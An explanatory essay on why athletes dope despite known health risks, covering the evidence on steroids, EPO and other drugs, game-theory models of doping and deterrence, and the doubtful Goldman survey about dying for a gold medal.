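# Doping in competitive sport: why athletes who know the risks still take performance-enhancing drugs

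## What doping is and why knowing the risks may not stop it

Doping means using prohibited substances or methods to perform better in a sport. Many athletes have doped knowing that it could damage their health, and professional road cycling in the 1990s shows how this happens. *Report to the President of the Union Cycliste Internationale* (Marty, Nicholson and Haas, 2015), the product of an inquiry that cycling's world federation set up into its own past, describes a story typical of the period. A gifted amateur who has never doped turns professional and finds that riders he used to compete with closely are now much faster than he is. He soon realizes that drugs are the reason, and he can either dope too or drop out of the sport. Tygart, head of the US Anti-Doping Agency, described the same dilemma in 2012 in *Statement From USADA CEO Travis T. Tygart Regarding The U.S. Postal Service*, and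 added that many athletes had quit because they refused to endanger their health.

Explaining the dangers of doping is a poor way to prevent it, because a newcomer who fully understands them still has the same two options.

### The drugs

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), founded in 1999, sets the common code and the list of prohibited substances. The legal definition of doping in its *World Anti-Doping Code 2021* (2020) is wider than the everyday one and includes dodging a test, trafficking in drugs and covering up for somebody else. To list a substance, WADA must find that it meets two of three criteria: it can improve performance, it can harm the athlete, or it violates the "spirit of sport". A drug can therefore be banned without being dangerous. Four families of drugs matter most here, and the evidence on them is uneven.

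Anabolic steroids are testosterone and related drugs that build muscle and speed recovery. They act on receptors in the muscle, which then makes more protein and breaks less of it down. There is little doubt that they work. *Review of WADA Prohibited Substances* (2018) lists three studies, with 91 participants in total, in which steroids combined with strength training improved various measures of strength and power by roughly 10 to 23 percent.

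The main worry is the heart. Del Río-Solá, Martin-Hernandez and Santos-Lozano (2026), in *Anabolic–Androgenic Steroid Use, All-Cause Mortality, and Major Cardiovascular Outcomes*, pooled three groups of steroid users and found that users were about 2.6 times as likely to die during follow-up as the comparison groups. In the largest group, from Denmark, users had three times the rate of heart attacks and nearly nine times the rate of cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle. These findings don't prove that steroids caused the deaths. More than half of the Danish "users" were classified as users because they refused a drug test, and people who take steroids differ from people who don't in other ways. When one Swedish study adjusted for education, country of birth and past drug and alcohol abuse, users' risk fell from about twice that of the comparison group to 1.7 times.

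Even with a ratio like 2.6, the yearly risk of dying can be small. In the Danish group, there were about 2.5 deaths a year per thousand users, compared with 0.9 per thousand among the others (the Swedish death rates were much higher in both groups). A young athlete could know these figures and still decide to accept the risk to avoid the near certainty of losing a career.

Some of the damage also seems to heal, at least at first. *Cardiovascular Implications of the Enhanced Games* (Vecchiato, Palermi and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that followed gym-goers through a course of steroids lasting about 16 weeks. Their hearts grew heavier and pumped less well, then returned to normal after a median of eight months off the drugs. Long-term users do worse. *Illicit Anabolic Steroid Use and Cardiovascular Status in Men and Women* (2025) found that, among 164 recreational athletes, calcium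 deposits in the coronary arteries and weaker heart function were associated with greater lifetime exposure, most clearly after more than five years of use. An athlete can therefore easily think that one more season will do no harm. Nearly all of the people studied were recreational lifters, though, so the risk to an elite athlete supervised by a doctor is largely unknown.

EPO (erythropoietin) is a hormone that raises the number of red blood cells and so the amount of oxygen the blood carries. *Recombinant Human Erythropoietin Effects on Well-Trained Athletes' Endurance Performance* (Alberdi-Garciandia and Santos-Concejero, 2025) reviewed ten studies and found that EPO raised athletes' haematocrit (the percentage of blood volume made up of red cells) and their maximum rate of oxygen uptake, whatever the total dose. However, *Review of WADA Prohibited Substances* found gains only on laboratory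 measures, such as oxygen uptake and time to exhaustion, and no evidence on the kind of endurance that decides a race.

Riders did not share these doubts. Marty and colleagues gathered estimates of a 10 to 15 percent gain, and no one they interviewed thought EPO did nothing. The riders' belief matters more than the trial results for explaining why people doped, because a rider who thinks his rivals have a 10 percent advantage will act on that whether or not it has been proven.

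EPO thickens the blood, and dehydration during a long race thickens it further, which can lead to clots, strokes or heart failure. Former riders told Marty and colleagues that they had to get up in the middle of the night and pedal a fixed bicycle in their rooms to keep their blood moving, which suggests they understood the health risk well.

The evidence that growth hormone improves performance is much weaker. Cyclists took it to recover faster, but the best result in *Review of WADA Prohibited Substances* is a 3.9 percent improvement on a sprint test, in untrained people. Vecchiato and colleagues find the strongest evidence of benefit for steroids and EPO-type drugs, and warn that the other drugs, including growth hormone, may still disrupt metabolism or harm the heart.

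Stimulants such as amphetamines, the oldest of the four, hold off fatigue. Governments and sports bodies began to pay attention to their risks after the Danish cyclist Knud Jensen died at the 1960 Olympics in Rome. Seven years later, the British rider Tom Simpson died on Mont Ventoux during the Tour de France with amphetamines and alcohol in his blood. WADA bans stimulants only in competition but bans steroids, EPO and growth hormone all year, according to the Athletics Integrity Unit's *Understand the Prohibited List*. The year-round ban makes sense for drugs that an athlete can take in training and benefit from months later.

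Athletes who dope seldom use only one family of drugs. According to *Safety Implications of Off-Label Medication Use in Athletes* (2024), athletes commonly take several drugs at once, often without proper medical guidance, and the risks compound.

### Hockey helmets

The best-known example of people knowingly running a risk like this comes from professional ice hockey. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) describes how players skated without helmets even after Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a brain injury from a hockey stick. One player told *Newsweek* that going without a helmet was foolish, but that he did it "because the other guys don't". He said nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one. Another player, Don Awrey, was so shaken by the sight of Green that he announced he would start wearing a helmet whatever anybody said, but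 Schelling reports that he still played without one. A column in the Taipei Times (2005) retells the example and adds that players almost always favour a helmet rule when they vote in secret.

Awrey was well informed about head injuries, but he didn't wear a helmet because not everyone else in his league wore one.

This is a race to the bottom, a contest in which each competitor's best move leaves all of them worse off than if none had made it. Suppose two riders are equally talented. A rider who dopes will beat a clean rival and at least keep up with a doped one, so doping is the better choice either way. In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, a choice that is best for a player whatever the others do is called a dominant strategy. The rival reasons the same way, so both dope and finish about where they would have finished clean,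 but now both have thicker blood. Both would have preferred the clean race. This makes doping a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which the harmful choice is dominant for each player though all prefer that nobody make it.

The outcome is also stable, because if only one of the two riders gives up doping, he loses. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Such an outcome isn't necessarily a good one.

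Doping might have the more hopeful structure of an assurance game, in which each athlete prefers to stay clean if the others stay clean and to dope if the others dope. Both outcomes are stable, and athletes may be stuck in the doping one only because each expects the others to dope. In Schelling's example of such a game, people sit in a circle, each with a lamp too weak to read by alone, but anyone can read if both neighbours' lamps are also lit. Everybody keeps their lamp on as long as everybody else does. If the same people sit in a line, the two at the ends have only one neighbour each, so they cannot read and switch off their lamps. The people next to them then cannot read either and do the same, and so on towards the middle. In much the same way, a few athletes who will dope no matter what could lead the others in a clean sport to start doping.

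The two games call for different remedies. In an assurance game, it is enough to convince athletes that their rivals are clean, because they will then want to stay clean themselves. In a prisoner's dilemma, convincing them changes nothing, because doping is the way to beat clean rivals. The hockey story could fit either game, depending on why the players went without helmets, and *Newsweek* gave several reasons. If players feared ridicule, the problem would vanish once most of them wore helmets. If they believed that helmets made them play worse, as many did, a lone player without one would keep his edge, and only a rule would solve the problem. Athletes who think about doping probably include some who would hate to win that way and some who wouldn't mind.

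Mutual restraint is harder to achieve among many competitors. Schelling asks how large a group must be for its members to gain from holding back even if everyone else does not. For some problems, a fairly small group is enough. But a bicycle race has few prizes, so a large group of riders who gave up EPO together could still lose all of them to a few who hadn't.

### What an athlete can and cannot know

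For this problem, an athlete has full knowledge if he knows that the drug endangers his health, that his rivals dope, and that all of them would be better off if nobody did. Real athletes may not meet all of these conditions. The evidence on health is still patchy, so an athlete who "knows the risk" usually knows only that there is a serious one. He can also be wrong about his rivals. Marty and colleagues cite research showing that athletes who have used drugs tend to overestimate how many others do, although they add that it would have been hard to overestimate in cycling from the early 1990s to the mid or late 2000s. Some athletes may also prefer a doped race to a clean one, because bodies respond differently to EPO and a rider may gain more from it than his rivals do.

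Even an athlete who knows all the risks has no proof of whether any given rival is doping, and no way to make everyone stop.

Anyone in the arena can see who is wearing a helmet, but doping is hidden. Schelling points out that some choices are invisible, and that people cannot reveal a few of these even if they want to. A clean athlete is in roughly that position. He can say that he has never tested positive, but Marty and colleagues observe that riders who doped used to say the same. Cycling's code of silence made the problem worse. Riders talked about doping fairly openly among themselves but kept it from outsiders, and those who broke ranks could be punished. One rider refused to dope with his team and found at the next event that the team had orders to ride against him.

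A promise to stay clean is worth little if nobody can tell who has broken it. Schelling remarks that enforcement usually depends on whether somebody can monitor individual choices or only the totals. Knowing the total doesn't help much here, because a survey showing that a third of the field dopes doesn't identify which athletes do.

### Testing and sanctions

Anti-doping rules are meant to fill both gaps by binding everyone who wants to compete and checking them individually. Under the World Anti-Doping Agency's Code, officials may take samples in and out of competition. Athletes in a registered testing pool must report their whereabouts, and three missed tests or reporting failures within twelve months count as a violation, as does refusing a test. Athletes are responsible for any prohibited substance found in their bodies, whether or not they meant to take it, unless they have a medical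 exemption. The authorities must prove a violation to the "comfortable satisfaction" of a hearing panel, a standard between the balance of probability and proof beyond reasonable doubt. In individual sports, an athlete who fails a test at a competition automatically loses the result and any medal or prize. The standard ban is four years for intentional doping and two years otherwise, and for some substances the athlete must prove the lack of intent. A revised Code takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sport Integrity Australia. The World Anti-Doping Agency's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* keeps the rule that intent is irrelevant to whether a violation occurred, and the law firm Global Sports Advocates expects the two-year and four-year bans to remain, with more room for reductions.

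A doping ban changes an athlete's best choice only if getting caught is likely enough and the consequences are severe enough. Scientific American's *The Doping Game* (2008) models cycling as a prisoner's dilemma with made-up but plausible payoffs. In its example, doping is the better choice whatever the rival does, until the penalty and the chance of detection both rise steeply.

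## The doping game and the deterrence it requires

Economists have built a simple model of an athlete's choice whether to dope, based on the size of the prize, the chance of getting caught and the penalty. They can use it to calculate how much deterrence is enough. The model also implies that too little deterrence can leave athletes worse off than none.

According to Haugen's *The doping dilemma is not the only dilemma in sport* (2023), the Norwegian sports philosopher Gunnar Breivik was the first to describe doping as a prisoner's dilemma, in 1987. Haugen added the algebra in *The Performance-Enhancing Drug Game* (2004). In this model, two equally good athletes compete for a prize, a, and the loser gets nothing. Each decides whether to take a drug without knowing what the other will do. A doped athlete always beats a clean one. If both dope or neither does, each wins half the time. Testers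 catch a doper with probability r, and being caught carries a penalty of c, so the expected penalty for doping is rc.

Haugen's c includes side effects, which is a little odd, because a drug can harm an athlete whether or not he fails a test. Leadbetter (2020), in *Doping in Sport*, a doctoral thesis in economics, separates health costs from the penalty. The version below extends Haugen's model in the same way, with a health cost h that every doper pays. An athlete can then expect the following:

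| | Rival stays clean | Rival dopes |
|---|---|---|
| **Athlete stays clean** | a/2 | 0 |
| **Athlete dopes** | a − rc − h | a/2 − rc − h |

Doping raises the athlete's expected winnings from a/2 to a against a clean rival, and from nothing to a/2 against a doped one. In both cases he gains a/2 and loses rc + h, so doping is the dominant strategy whenever a/2 is greater than rc + h. Both athletes then dope and end up with a/2 − rc − h each, when they could have had a/2 each if both had stayed clean. Once rc + h rises above a/2, staying clean becomes dominant, so a/2 is the deterrence threshold.

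Haugen thinks the prize is usually big enough to make doping worthwhile at the top of a sport, where a few athletes earn a great deal and most earn almost nothing. He also notes that hard training fits the same model. If r is 1 and c is the effort, two athletes will both train hard and still finish level. The same applies to better diets and faster shoes, though he doubts that it holds for most ordinary businesses, because their profit margins are thinner. The prisoner's dilemma therefore can't be the whole case for banning drugs, since it applies equally to training, which nobody wants to ban.

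### A worked example

Suppose, in arbitrary units, that the prize is worth 100, a doper loses 200 if caught, and the damage to his health counts as a loss of 15. The deterrence threshold is half the prize, or 50.

| Chance of detection (r) | Health cost (h) | Expected cost of doping (rc + h) | Both athletes | Each expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 15 | 35 | dope | 15 |
| 0.15 | 15 | 45 | dope | 5 |
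| 0.20 | 15 | 55 | stay clean | 50 |
| 0.10 | 25 | 45 | dope | 5 |
| 0.15 | 25 | 55 | stay clean | 50 |

With a 10 percent chance of detection, both athletes dope and each expects a payoff of 15, compared with 50 in a clean contest. At 15 percent, both still dope, but they are penalised more often and each expects only 5. With no testing, each would expect 35. This is why Haugen warns that anti-doping work with little or no effect can leave everybody worse off. At 20 percent, both athletes stay clean and expect 50. They stop doping once the chance of detection passes 17.5 percent, so a testing programme leaves them worst off if it stops just below that level.

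Suppose detection is again 10 percent, but doctors discover that the drug is more harmful than anyone thought, so h is 25 instead of 15. Both athletes believe the doctors but still dope, because the extra harm is smaller than what an athlete gives up by staying clean. The warning would change their decision only if h passed 30.

In the last row of the table, the warning and 15 percent detection together stop the doping, although neither is enough alone. Accurate health information reduces the amount of testing a sport needs, in this case by lowering the required detection rate from 17.5 percent to 12.5 percent. Real athletes also differ in how much they fear for their health, so a warning should dissuade some of those already close to the threshold from doping.

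Bigger prizes, by contrast, raise the chance of detection needed to deter doping. If the prize rises from 100 to 150 and everything else stays the same, the required chance goes from 17.5 to 30 percent. Berentsen (2002), in *The Economics of Doping*, suggested that rising prizes and salaries could be one reason for the surge in doping cases in the late 1990s.

Instead of testing more, a sport could impose harsher penalties. Leadbetter notes that doubling the penalty has the same effect as doubling the chance of detection, provided athletes care only about their average result. With 10 percent detection, a penalty above 350 would keep both athletes clean. But a sport can take only so much away from an athlete, and even a lifetime ban may not deter a young one who has little chance of reaching the top without drugs.

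In Haugen's simple model, a doper also keeps the prize after a positive test, whereas under the World Anti-Doping Agency's Code the doper loses it. If the prize goes to a clean rival, getting caught leaves the doper 300 worse off in the example, and the chance of detection only needs to exceed about 12 percent to deter doping. Losing the prize is a weak deterrent on its own, because without any further penalty the chance of detection would have to exceed 35 percent, or 50 percent for a harmless drug. Leadbetter considers anything near 50 percent unrealistic for many drugs.

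These percentages depend heavily on the assumed payoffs. In the cycling example from Scientific American, a lone doper wins a Tour de France worth $10 million instead of having an ordinary season worth $1 million. A rider with clean rivals then gains from doping until the chance of detection reaches about 82 percent if the penalty is $1 million, or 60 percent if it is $5 million. The 17.5 percent figure is therefore not a suitable target for a real sport. Haugen concludes that anti-doping work should differ from one sport to another.

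Leadbetter describes a survey that offers some evidence that athletes weigh up doping in this way. A large number of sportspeople judged when a fictional athlete called Kim would be most likely to dope. The most important factors were a quick improvement in performance, money, health effects, the chance of getting caught and the consequences, which are close to the model's list of a, r, c and h. Judging Kim is easier than deciding for yourself, and people may not admit to everything that would sway them. But the model only requires athletes to respond to the main risks and rewards, not to calculate them exactly, and steroids or EPO take enough planning that few people can use them on a whim.

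### More than two athletes

Most races have more than two competitors and more than one prize. Haugen, Nepusz and Petróczi (2013), in *The Multi-Player Performance-Enhancing Drug Game*, extend the model to n equally good athletes. In this version, the dopers take the top places in random order, and the clean athletes take the places below.

In the simplest case, the prize falls by the same amount, d, from each place to the next. In a final with eight runners, if nobody else dopes, a clean runner finishes in place 4.5 on average, and doping moves him up to first. If all seven rivals dope, a clean runner comes eighth, and doping moves him up to 4.5 on average. If three rivals dope, doping moves him from an average of sixth to an average of 2.5. In each case he gains 3.5 places, worth 3.5d. With n athletes, the gain is (n − 1)d/2, however many rivals dope.

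An athlete in such a race doesn't need to guess what his rivals are doing. Everyone dopes if (n − 1)d/2 is greater than rc + h, and nobody does if it is smaller. When first place is worth 100 and last place nothing, doping in the eight-runner final gains an athlete 50, as it did with two athletes, so the threshold and the required chance of detection are unchanged.

That result doesn't hold when the steps are unequal. Suppose the winner of the final takes 100 and the other seven get nothing. The first runner to dope raises his expected winnings from 12.5 to 100. If the other seven already dope, the eighth raises his from 0 to only 12.5. At the original 10 percent chance of detection, where doping costs 35, the stable outcome is that two runners dope. Each wins half the time on average, so each expects 50 minus 35, or 15. With a third doper, each would win only about 33 on average, less than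 the 35 that doping costs.

This is no longer quite a prisoner's dilemma, because not everyone would prefer a clean race. The six clean runners get nothing, but the two dopers do slightly better than the 12.5 they would expect if nobody doped. The model doesn't determine which two will dope. Leadbetter speculates that athletes may decide based on things like age or nationality, with younger athletes holding back while older ones dope. Keeping the whole field clean is also much harder now, because doping has to cost more than 87.5, which requires a detection rate of over 36 percent.

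Haugen and colleagues find that the range of costs in which only some athletes dope widens as the field grows. In a winner-take-all contest for a prize of 100, there is no such range with two athletes, but it runs from about 33 to 67 with three and from 12.5 to 87.5 with eight. Their example is cross-country skiing, where organisers have replaced many races against the clock with mass starts. More skiers now have a real chance of winning, which television audiences like, but this makes doping harder to predict.

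In the example, a sport could stop doping by spreading out the prize money. If the same 100 is divided among the eight finalists in equal steps, the winner gets 25 and an athlete gains only 12.5 by doping. That is less than the health cost, so nobody dopes even without tests. Haugen and colleagues warn against treating this as a solution, because spectators want to see athletes try as hard as they can, and flatter prizes give athletes less reason to try.

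Leadbetter tested the effect of prizes on cheating in an experiment. Groups of six people had ten minutes to solve as many mazes as they could. In the winner-take-all groups, the winner got £20 and everyone else £5, while in the others the payments fell gradually from £10 to £5. Some participants expected someone to check their mazes, and others knew that nobody would. In the first round, people completed more mazes with the gradual prizes, although there was some evidence of more cheating in the winner-take-all groups. In the second round, after participants had seen their results, the winner-take-all groups completed more mazes, apparently because they cheated more. This only partially supports the theory, and solving mazes for £20 is very different from taking EPO. But the results suggest that people may need some experience of a contest before they respond to its incentives.

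### When one athlete is better

Berentsen shows that the prisoner's dilemma depends on the athletes being equally good, or close to it. Suppose a favourite beats an underdog 80 percent of the time when both are clean, and also when both dope. If only one dopes, that athlete always wins. The prize is still 100, and doping costs 45, as it does when the chance of detection is 15 percent.

If the underdog is clean, the favourite can gain only 20 by doping, so he stays clean. But then the underdog can gain 80 by doping, so he does. The favourite now has a reason to dope too, because it restores his 80 percent chance of winning. Once both are doping, the underdog gains only 20 from it, so he stops, and the favourite no longer needs to dope. Neither athlete has a dominant strategy, and no pair of fixed choices is stable.

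In the only equilibrium, each athlete dopes at random, just often enough that the other does equally well by doping or staying clean. The favourite dopes 58 percent of the time and the underdog 42 percent. Although the favourite dopes more often, he wins only 73 percent of the time instead of 80. Both athletes would still be better off if doping were impossible. The favourite's expected payoff is about 47 instead of 80, and the underdog's is about 8 instead of 20.

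When the chance of detection rises from 10 to 15 percent, the favourite dopes less often (58 percent of the time instead of 75), but the underdog dopes more often (42 percent instead of 25). The two figures always add up to 100 percent within this range, so on average one of the two athletes is doped however much testing improves. The underdog stops doping only when the chance of detection passes 32.5 percent, nearly twice the level needed to deter two equal athletes. Testing therefore has to deter the athlete with the most to gain from doping, who may not be the favourite.

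An athlete who dopes may not even have a chance of winning. Leadbetter gives the example of average athletes competing for the last few places on an Olympic team. The stars are sure of their places, but for an average athlete a place could decide whether he has a career. In another of his models, where athletes also choose how hard to work, the best and the worst stay clean and those close to the cut-off dope. That model leaves out luck, which gives athletes further from the cut-off some reason to dope as well.

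A penalty high enough to stop even the underdog from doping may also keep him from competing, because tests sometimes accuse clean athletes. Suppose tests wrongly accuse 5 percent of clean athletes and the penalty is 500. A clean underdog who expects to win 20 then faces an expected penalty of 25, so he is better off staying at home. Berentsen proves that when the winner and the loser face the same penalty, as they did under the Olympic rules of the time, there are cases in which no penalty is both high enough to deter the underdog from doping and low enough for him to compete clean.

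Berentsen's solution is to punish the winner more than the loser. If only winners pay the 500, the clean underdog wins a fifth of the time and tests positive in 5 percent of those cases, so he expects to lose just 5. An underdog who dopes against a clean favourite always wins, so he faces the full penalty. Berentsen also shows that such a scheme can keep both athletes clean with fewer tests. The law may not allow a sport to raise the winner's penalty as far as the scheme requires, but in some cases dropping the loser's penalty alone reduces the number of tests needed.

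The scheme makes sense for a contest between two people, but Berentsen leaves open whether it works with many athletes and several prizes. Leadbetter's Olympic example suggests a difficulty, because a penalty aimed at medallists would miss an athlete who dopes to finish tenth and make the team. The penalties would have to apply to whichever places athletes are competing for. Today's rules already slightly resemble Berentsen's scheme, since only medallists have a medal to lose if they fail a test.

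### A taste for fair play

The athletes in Haugen's model care only about the prize, the penalty and their health. In *The Performance-Enhancing Drug Game Reconsidered*, Eber (2008) adds a sense of fair play and finds that this can turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

In the earlier example of two equal athletes and 10 percent detection, an athlete who dopes against a clean rival expects 65. Subtracting 20 for guilt leaves 45, which is less than the 50 he gets by staying clean, so he prefers to stay clean as long as his rival does. If his rival dopes, he feels no guilt about doping too, and he still prefers the 15 he expects from doping to the nothing he gets by staying clean. With guilt included, both athletes staying clean is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both doping. *Doping and Fair Play* (Eber, 2009) calls such athletes "conditional cooperators".

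Information about rivals therefore matters, but it has to be convincing. If an athlete thinks there is an even chance that his rival dopes, he expects a payoff of 30 from doping and 25 from staying clean, so he dopes. He stays clean only if he is more than 75 percent sure that his rival is clean. Eber calls doping the "risk-dominant" equilibrium because it is the safer choice for an athlete who has no idea what his rival will do. Leadbetter adds that in experiments with games like this, people are more likely to reach the risk-dominant outcome than the one that is better for everybody.

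Moderate testing looks much better in this version. Raising detection from 10 to 15 percent left purely self-interested athletes worse off without changing what they did. For athletes with a sense of fair play, the same increase cuts the confidence they need to stay clean from 75 percent to 25 percent. Tests too weak to deter a determined cheat might still be enough for athletes who would prefer to stay clean.

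Eber suggests that athletes could coordinate by talking to each other before they compete and signing an anti-doping charter. But an athlete who plans to dope loses nothing by signing. In the example, he gets 45 if his rival stays clean and 15 if his rival dopes. Like an honest athlete, he wants his rival to believe that he is clean, so he will happily sign. At best, a charter can remind honest athletes that others feel as they do.

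Guilt also has to be strong enough to deter doping, which in this example means more than 15. If one athlete's guilt is only 10, he will dope whatever his rival does, and his rival will dope in response, even if he would have felt very guilty about doping first. Resentment makes staying clean harder still. If losing to a cheat feels 10 worse than just losing, an athlete has to be 83 percent confident that his rival will stay clean before he will risk it himself. Leadbetter concludes that neither social norms nor penalties are likely to be enough alone, but that the combination might be.

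Haugen and colleagues mention a survey that sorted athletes by how they ranked possible outcomes. Those who wanted to win at any cost clearly dominated among the drug users, but some users cared more about the process of competing than about the result. Some of these athletes may have been willing to compete clean if their rivals did, but had concluded that their rivals were doping.

### Testers, coaches and newcomers

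These examples treat the chance of detection as fixed, but it depends on how much testing someone decides to do. Buechel, Emrich and Pohlkamp (2016) explain that economists usually treat this as an inspection game, in which athletes want to dope without getting caught and testers want to catch dopers without wasting tests on clean athletes. If every athlete were clean, testers would have little reason to pay for tests, but if they stopped testing, athletes would start doping again. Neither side can settle on a fixed choice, so the model predicts an intermediate amount of doping. The model also assumes that testers want to catch dopers, but organisers and sponsors may not want them caught.

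Athletes also rarely make the decision alone. Coaches, doctors and officials can profit from a doped athlete's success, and some athletes don't even know that their coach is giving them drugs. *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?* (2025) examines the effect of making the people behind a competitor liable along with him. In theory, joint liability can increase cheating when fines are low, just as weak testing can backfire. In the paper's experiment, it significantly reduced cheating when fines were high.

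Penalties may also affect who takes up a sport. Suppose that each athlete must give up the equivalent of 10, in money and years of training, to prepare for the contest in the original example. At 10 percent detection, both expect to earn 15 from competing, so both enter. At 15 percent they would expect only 5, and one of them is better off doing something else. At 20 percent the contest is clean, both expect 50, and both enter again. Leadbetter finds the same pattern with larger fields, where penalties can drive athletes away if they are too weak to stop doping but should attract them if they are strong enough to stop it.

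A smaller field means fewer doped athletes, but Leadbetter expects the young athletes who object most strongly to doping to go elsewhere, leaving behind those who object least. The scruples of the athletes who leave could have kept a clean contest stable, so each departure makes it harder for the rest to trust each other.

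## The Goldman question: would athletes die for a gold medal?

In the models above, an athlete dopes only if the expected gain outweighs the damage to his health and the expected penalty. One much-repeated survey seems to show that many athletes hardly care about their health. In 1984, the American doctor Robert Goldman reported that about half of the top athletes he had asked said they would take a drug that guaranteed them victory for five years and then killed them.

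If that were true, the race to the bottom would explain much less. Athletes willing to die for a win wouldn't need pressure from doped rivals to take drugs, and it is hard to see what warning or penalty would stop them. But Goldman gave very few details of his survey, and when other researchers asked similar questions, almost everyone said no.

### Where the figure came from

Goldman took the idea from Gabe Mirkin, another sports doctor. Moston, Hutchinson and Engelberg (2017), in *Dying to Win?*, traced it to a book Mirkin co-wrote in 1978. Mirkin said he had asked top runners whether they would take a pill that would make them Olympic champions and kill them within a year, and that more than half said yes. He didn't describe his methods. An essay published by the Sports Integrity Initiative, a sports news site, quotes the book as saying he polled "more than a hundred top runners", but in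 a 1984 review of Goldman's book, Mirkin wrote that he had asked "several runners".

Goldman put his version of the question to 198 "world-class" athletes, mostly weightlifters and field athletes. He offered them a "magic drug" that would win them every competition they entered for five years, from the Olympic decathlon to Mr. Universe, with the "minor drawback" that it would then kill them. He reported that 103, or 52 percent, said yes. Moston and colleagues point out that he didn't explain how he chose the athletes. They also find it curious that Mirkin and Goldman got almost the same result, although Mirkin's pill killed in one year and Goldman's in five. Goldman considered that athletes might be saying yes only because they knew no such drug existed, but dismissed the idea.

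*Sports Illustrated* spread the story in 1997 by describing a 1995 poll in which 195 of 198 athletes said they would take a banned drug if they were sure to win and not get caught. More than half said they would still take it if it killed them after five years. According to the magazine, Goldman had run the survey every two years since 1982 and got about the same answer each time. Moston and colleagues could not find support for much of this in Goldman's books, which mention only "a series of polls" in the mid and late 1980s. Other writers changed the story further. The Sports Integrity Initiative's essay cites one book in which the drug merely "could" kill the athlete, and another that put the share saying yes at over 90 percent.

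Adelphi University, whose researcher Jules Woolf has studied the question, says the figure served as a justification for rigorous anti-doping practices worldwide. Moston and colleagues, however, find little evidence that it directly shaped any policy. They think it gave implicit support to rules that intrude on athletes' privacy, because people who would die to win seem to need protection from themselves.

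In 2016, Nicole Sapstead, the head of UK Anti-Doping, used the figure to argue against a tougher law. A parliamentary committee asked her whether the threat of a criminal charge might deter young athletes. She replied that most athletes in one study would take a winning pill even if it killed them, so she wondered whether prosecution would make any difference. If that argument is sound, it also counts against the bans her own agency relied on.

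### Asking the question again

Goldman had no comparison group, so Connor and Mazanov (2009), in *Would you dope?*, put a similar question to the general public. They telephoned 250 adults in Sydney and asked whether they would take an illegal, undetectable drug that guaranteed an Olympic gold medal but would kill them in five years. Half heard about the medal first and half heard about the death first. Two people said yes, one from each half.

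Connor and Mazanov accepted Goldman's 52 percent as fact and concluded that athletes have an "alarming flaw" in how they make health decisions. But they admitted that a 50-year-old woman may not care about an Olympic medal, and suggested asking about success she could still imagine, such as becoming a famous actress.

Connor, Woolf and Mazanov (2013), in *Would they dope?*, recruited 212 athletes at a track and field meeting in Canada, in exchange for a bottle of Gatorade. Their average age was about 21. The study counted anyone who had competed at state or provincial level as elite, but more than three quarters had reached a national championship or competed internationally. It randomly assigned some athletes to answer an interviewer, as Goldman's athletes had, and the rest to answer anonymously on a laptop. Each considered three drugs that would guarantee an Olympic gold medal.

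| Drug | Kills the athlete in five years? | Athletes who said yes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal but undetectable | Yes | 2 of 212 | 0.9% |
| Legal | Yes | 13 of 212 | 6.1% |
| Illegal but undetectable | No | 25 of 212 | 11.8% |

Neither the method of asking nor the order in which the question mentioned the medal and the death made a detectable difference. None of the 13 athletes who would take the legal, deadly drug would take the illegal one that did not kill them. They apparently minded cheating more than dying, an extreme version of the sense of fair play that Eber added to the doping game.

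Younger athletes gave similar answers. Moston and colleagues describe a postal survey of 403 British athletes aged 12 to 21. Three said they would take the drug if it did not shorten their lives, and 26 said they probably would. If it did shorten their lives, one said they would take it and three said they probably would.

Researchers disagree about why these results differ so much from Goldman's. Connor and colleagues think athletes may have changed since the 1980s. Athletes now know more about the dangers of drugs and face better tests, and doping now carries a stigma that may also make them less willing to admit to temptation. Hu, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Health and Performance Challenges in the Era of Human Enhancement*, also describe a fall in willingness from over 50 percent to under 1 percent. Moston and colleagues think the original figure was never reliable, in which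 case willingness may not have fallen.

Moston and colleagues have the better case, because measuring a change requires a reliable starting point. An older survey also supports them. In 2002, USADA, the US Anti-Doping Agency, reported that 81 percent of more than 700 Olympic and elite athletes would not take a performance-enhancing substance even if it would win them a gold medal. Seven years earlier, according to *Sports Illustrated*, nearly every athlete in Goldman's poll would have taken one. A flaw in the poll is a more likely explanation than such a rapid change in attitudes.

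The World Anti-Doping Agency, which funded the Canadian study, also had a stake in the answer. Connor's proposal had said that a fall in acceptance would be evidence that anti-doping rules and education had worked. Moston and colleagues note that an unchanged figure would have suited the agency too, by showing that athletes still needed protecting, but they credit Connor and colleagues with interpreting their results cautiously.

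Heinonen (2026), in *Carbon monoxide and other “tricks” in sports*, repeats the old figure that more than half of elite athletes would consider doping for guaranteed success even if it killed them within five years.

### Certain death and a risk of death

In a more recent study, *Dying to be successful?*, Dyer and Richardson (2026) added money to the question and surveyed 366 cyclists who race each other online. They asked eight versions in which the drug killed the rider after five years, and no more than 2.8 percent of riders accepted any of them. When they removed the certain death, as many as 28 percent accepted.

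That 28 percent was for a prize of $10 million. Bauer (2026), in *E-Cycling doping study*, reports that only 9.9 percent would take an illegal, undetectable drug for an Olympic gold medal if it would not kill them, which is close to the 11.8 percent among the track and field athletes. Most of the riders were amateurs whom the researchers found through Facebook groups, forums and Reddit. Even the best-paid online racer earned less than $170,000 in 2024, so the 28 percent is better evidence of what people would do for a fortune than of how far they would go to win a bicycle race.

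Real drugs are neither certain to kill nor completely safe. González, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *Trading Health Risks for Glory*, asked 2,888 American athletes in 50 sports about a drug that would win them Olympic gold but might cause a fatal heart problem. They varied the risk and estimated the level at which an athlete was as likely to accept the drug as to refuse it. This level averaged 7 to 14 percent, depending on sport and rank, and elite athletes were generally willing to accept the most risk. Patients accept similar risks for life-changing treatments, so these athletes were not unusually reckless.

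This is hard to reconcile with the Canadian study, in which 88 percent of athletes refused an illegal drug even when nobody said it would kill them. The wording may explain some of the difference. An athlete asked how much risk he would accept will probably think mainly about the risk, but a question about an illegal drug is also a question about cheating. The 7 to 14 percent probably reflects the danger athletes might tolerate if they had no other objection to the drug, and it doesn't mean that half of them would dope.

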